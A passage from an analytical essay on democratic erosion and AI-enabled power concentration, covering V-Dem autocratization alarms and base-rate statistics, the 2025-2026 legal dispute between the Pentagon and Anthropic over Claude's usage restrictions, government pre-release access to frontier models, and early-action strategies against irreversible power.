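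V-Dem's Watchlist, which names countries close to meeting the definition of autocratization, is a better test because V-Dem publishes it in advance. Ten countries newly met the definition in the data for 2025. Four of them had been on the previous year's list, and V-Dem had described two more, Croatia and Italy, as near misses. The other four included Kuwait and the United States, whose declines in 2025 were especially large. A list of countries already near the threshold will miss a sudden collapse, and it can also be slow to detect a gradual one. V-Dem dates the start of Cambodia's decline to 2015 but recognised it only in the 2025 data, after a decade of small losses had added up.

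In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Jack Goldstone and colleagues used a few facts about each country, such as its type of government and infant mortality rate, to predict civil wars and collapses of democratic government two years ahead. On past data, their model distinguished countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable with over 80% accuracy.

Because breakdowns are rare, even an alarm that catches most of them can be wrong most of the times it goes off. Suppose that a democracy has a 2% chance of breaking down in a given year, and that an alarm catches 80% of breakdowns but also goes off for 10% of the democracies that don't break down. Among 1,000 democracies watched for a year, it would go off for 16 of the 20 that broke down and 98 of the 980 that didn't, so only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, would be right. For the 87 democracies in V-Dem's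 count, that means about ten alarms a year, of which one or two would be right.

Waiting for several signs at once makes an alarm more reliable but misses more breakdowns. The table assumes that each sign has the error rates above and that their errors are independent.

| Signs required | Share of alarms that are right | Share of breakdowns caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 80% |
| 2 | 57% | 64% |
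| 3 | 91% | 51% |

Signs that power is becoming hard to reverse are not independent of each other. A government that censors newspapers is often harassing civic groups as well, and the same experts may score both. Three such signs might provide little more evidence than one. Court records, tax data and tests of AI systems would be closer to independent because they come from different sources.

The starting risk matters as much as the quality of the alarm. Of the 44 countries now in decline, 28 began as democracies, and 15 of those democracies (54%) have already broken down. In a group with that rate of breakdown, the same alarm would be right 90% of the time. It would probably perform worse in practice, because signs that distinguish declining countries from stable ones may not show which declining countries will break down.

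### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, demanded permission to use Claude for anything lawful. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

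On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth made the label formal on 3 March. The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*.

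Hegseth argued that no supplier should have a veto over the military. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar case. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military can't base its plans on a vital AI supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated when they wrote existing law.

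The courts have disagreed. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, applying a different statute, ruled two to one that the department could exclude Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the judges suggested at the hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the company were enough to justify excluding Claude. The California court had noted that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will.

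In this case, the developer could not directly inspect the military's use of its AI. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude existed only in the contract, and the company could not enforce them technically. The version for national security users records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can't see the scores. If the department had secretly broken the terms, the company might never have found out.

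Anthropic's refusal had the same weakness as an officer's refusal of an order, which is that the government could turn to someone else. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. But a victory for Anthropic could also have concentrated power, since a company that could overrule an elected government on military matters would hold power that voters can't easily remove. Congress could pass a law limiting both the company and the executive. By V-Dem's scores, however, Congress's hold on the executive has weakened more than any other part of American democracy.

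Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot, and it does show a government punishing a supplier for keeping limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also shows the courts acting as a check, because the government's lawyers argued their case before the judges and narrowed the ban. The original directive banned defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, but Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the lawyers later told the court that contractors could use Claude in work for other customers. It would be far more alarming if the government lost its final appeal and kept the ban anyway.

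The dispute is also a partial test of the department's dependence on AI. On 6 March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Officials evidently thought they could manage without Claude. But replacing one supplier with another does not show that the department could manage without AI, which would matter if every available system obeyed the same person. The order also does not show that the removal was completed, and in late August the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

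### Controls on releasing the best models

In June 2026 the US government gained more influence over which models reach the public. An executive order called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 30 June.

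The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. An October 2026 analysis on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Thirty days of early access is about a third of the gap between the best closed and downloadable models, so it does not yet give the government a commanding lead. If officials could delay a release indefinitely, they could make that lead much larger. The power to hold back a model is also a check on AI companies and their unelected leaders, and it may be the only quick way to stop a dangerous release. But the arrangement lacks a comparable check on the officials who use it. Published criteria, time limits and a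 right of appeal would help outsiders see whether the government was protecting the public or favouring friendly companies.

The June withdrawal was also an unplanned test of shutting down the two models. Users managed without them for more than two weeks, presumably by switching to others. That is a reassuring sign that users weren't too dependent on them, although the executive controlled the decision to turn the models off and on again.

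### Telling concentration from irreversibility

Power can be highly concentrated and still be easy to take away, as Orbán's defeat in April 2026 showed. To tell whether it is becoming irreversible, we have to look at what happens when people try to take it away. The worst signs would be a government that loses an election but stays in power, a court order that has no effect, or an AI system that officials try to shut down and can't.

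Some recent attempts at correction have failed. Venezuela's opposition won a supermajority in the legislature in 2015, but the government-controlled Supreme Court blocked most of what the legislature did. In Thailand, a court dissolved the party that had won the 2023 election. Other attempts have succeeded. Guatemala's president-elect, Bernardo Arévalo, took office in 2024 despite repeated efforts to overturn his victory, and South Korea's democracy survived its president's attempt to impose martial law later that year.

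American court rulings are harder to classify. Nord and colleagues report that the Trump administration has refused to follow some court orders. After the Supreme Court ruled against the president's tariffs in early 2026, he imposed a new 10% tariff under a different law. The ruling had an effect, but probably less than its supporters had hoped. Lawfare tracks the government's failures to comply with orders in habeas corpus cases, in which people challenge their detention as unlawful. The share of orders that officials obey, and how long they take to comply, would be a better measure than the number of violations, which can rise because more people sue.

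Even repeated failures to correct a concentration of power are weaker evidence of irreversibility than they seem. After three failed attempts, the 95% upper limit on each attempt's chance of success is still 63%, assuming the attempts were independent and equally likely to work. After ten failures it is 26%. A record with no failures is ambiguous, so observers need to ask whether anyone could have attempted a correction. North Korea's government has not ignored any lost elections or adverse court rulings, because nobody there can defeat it in an election or in court.

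Officials can test before a crisis whether an institution can still work without AI. A tax office or military headquarters could turn off its AI for a day without notice, then record which work stopped and how long staff took to resume it by hand. The drill should cover every AI system at once, or staff might switch from one to another.

### Acting early or waiting for proof

Early action matters because eroded democracies rarely recover fully. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) identifies 25 countries where governments have gradually eroded democracy since 1990. Only four have returned to their original level of democracy, and only Sri Lanka has stayed there for more than five years. This test is strict because a country must recover everything it lost, and the paper notes that some other studies have found less alarming results.

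Opponents have helped leaders gain power both by waiting too long and by reacting too strongly. In 2010 Turkey's government put 26 constitutional amendments to voters as a single package. Most were uncontroversial reforms, but several made it easier to fill the courts with loyalists. Many supporters of democracy judged the amendments one by one and voted yes. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez's opponents recognised the threat early, but responded with a failed coup, a general strike and later a boycott of the 2005 legislative elections. The boycott helped Chávez's party gain complete control of the legislature and the Supreme Court. Somer and McCoy add that if opposition leaders describe democracy as already lost, their supporters may see no point in voting.

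The right moment to act therefore depends on the response. Suppose an alarm has a 14% chance of being right, and a response would prevent half of the breakdowns that would otherwise follow. The response is then worth taking if its downsides are less than 7% as bad as a breakdown. An audit easily meets that standard, but a coup or a state of emergency does not, because it could itself destroy the democracy its supporters want to save.

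Several useful measures would do little harm if the alarm is false, because a government with honest intentions could still carry out its programme under them. Legislatures can set expiry dates for emergency powers and government AI contracts. They can also require a second supplier, enough trained staff to run essential services by hand, and a permanent record of who changed an AI system's instructions. Inspectors chosen by more than one party could examine military and police AI in secret, so the government would not have to reveal its methods to an enemy. Election bodies can keep paper ballots and admit observers.

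Somer and McCoy also describe "strategic alarmists", who believe that democracy is in danger but rely as far as possible on ordinary politics. They save rare but lawful measures, such as impeachment, until the threat is clearer to the public. In March 2025 the Democrats' leader in the US Senate helped the Republicans avoid a government shutdown, which angered many in his own party. Waiting made it easier for Democrats to agree. By January 2026, after immigration officers had killed two American citizens in Minneapolis, they were united in threatening a shutdown.

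AI could make such patience more dangerous. Hungarian voters could still remove Orbán after 16 years because his government depended on officials who would count the votes and accept the result. If a government replaces soldiers and officials with machines that only one office can instruct, the clearest evidence may appear after those people have lost the power to refuse orders. Legislatures should therefore require much less evidence to block that step than to remove a president. Somer and McCoy would reserve general strikes and civil disobedience for when nothing else can work. A government that refuses to leave after losing an election is such a case, but a general strike can force it out only if it still needs human workers.
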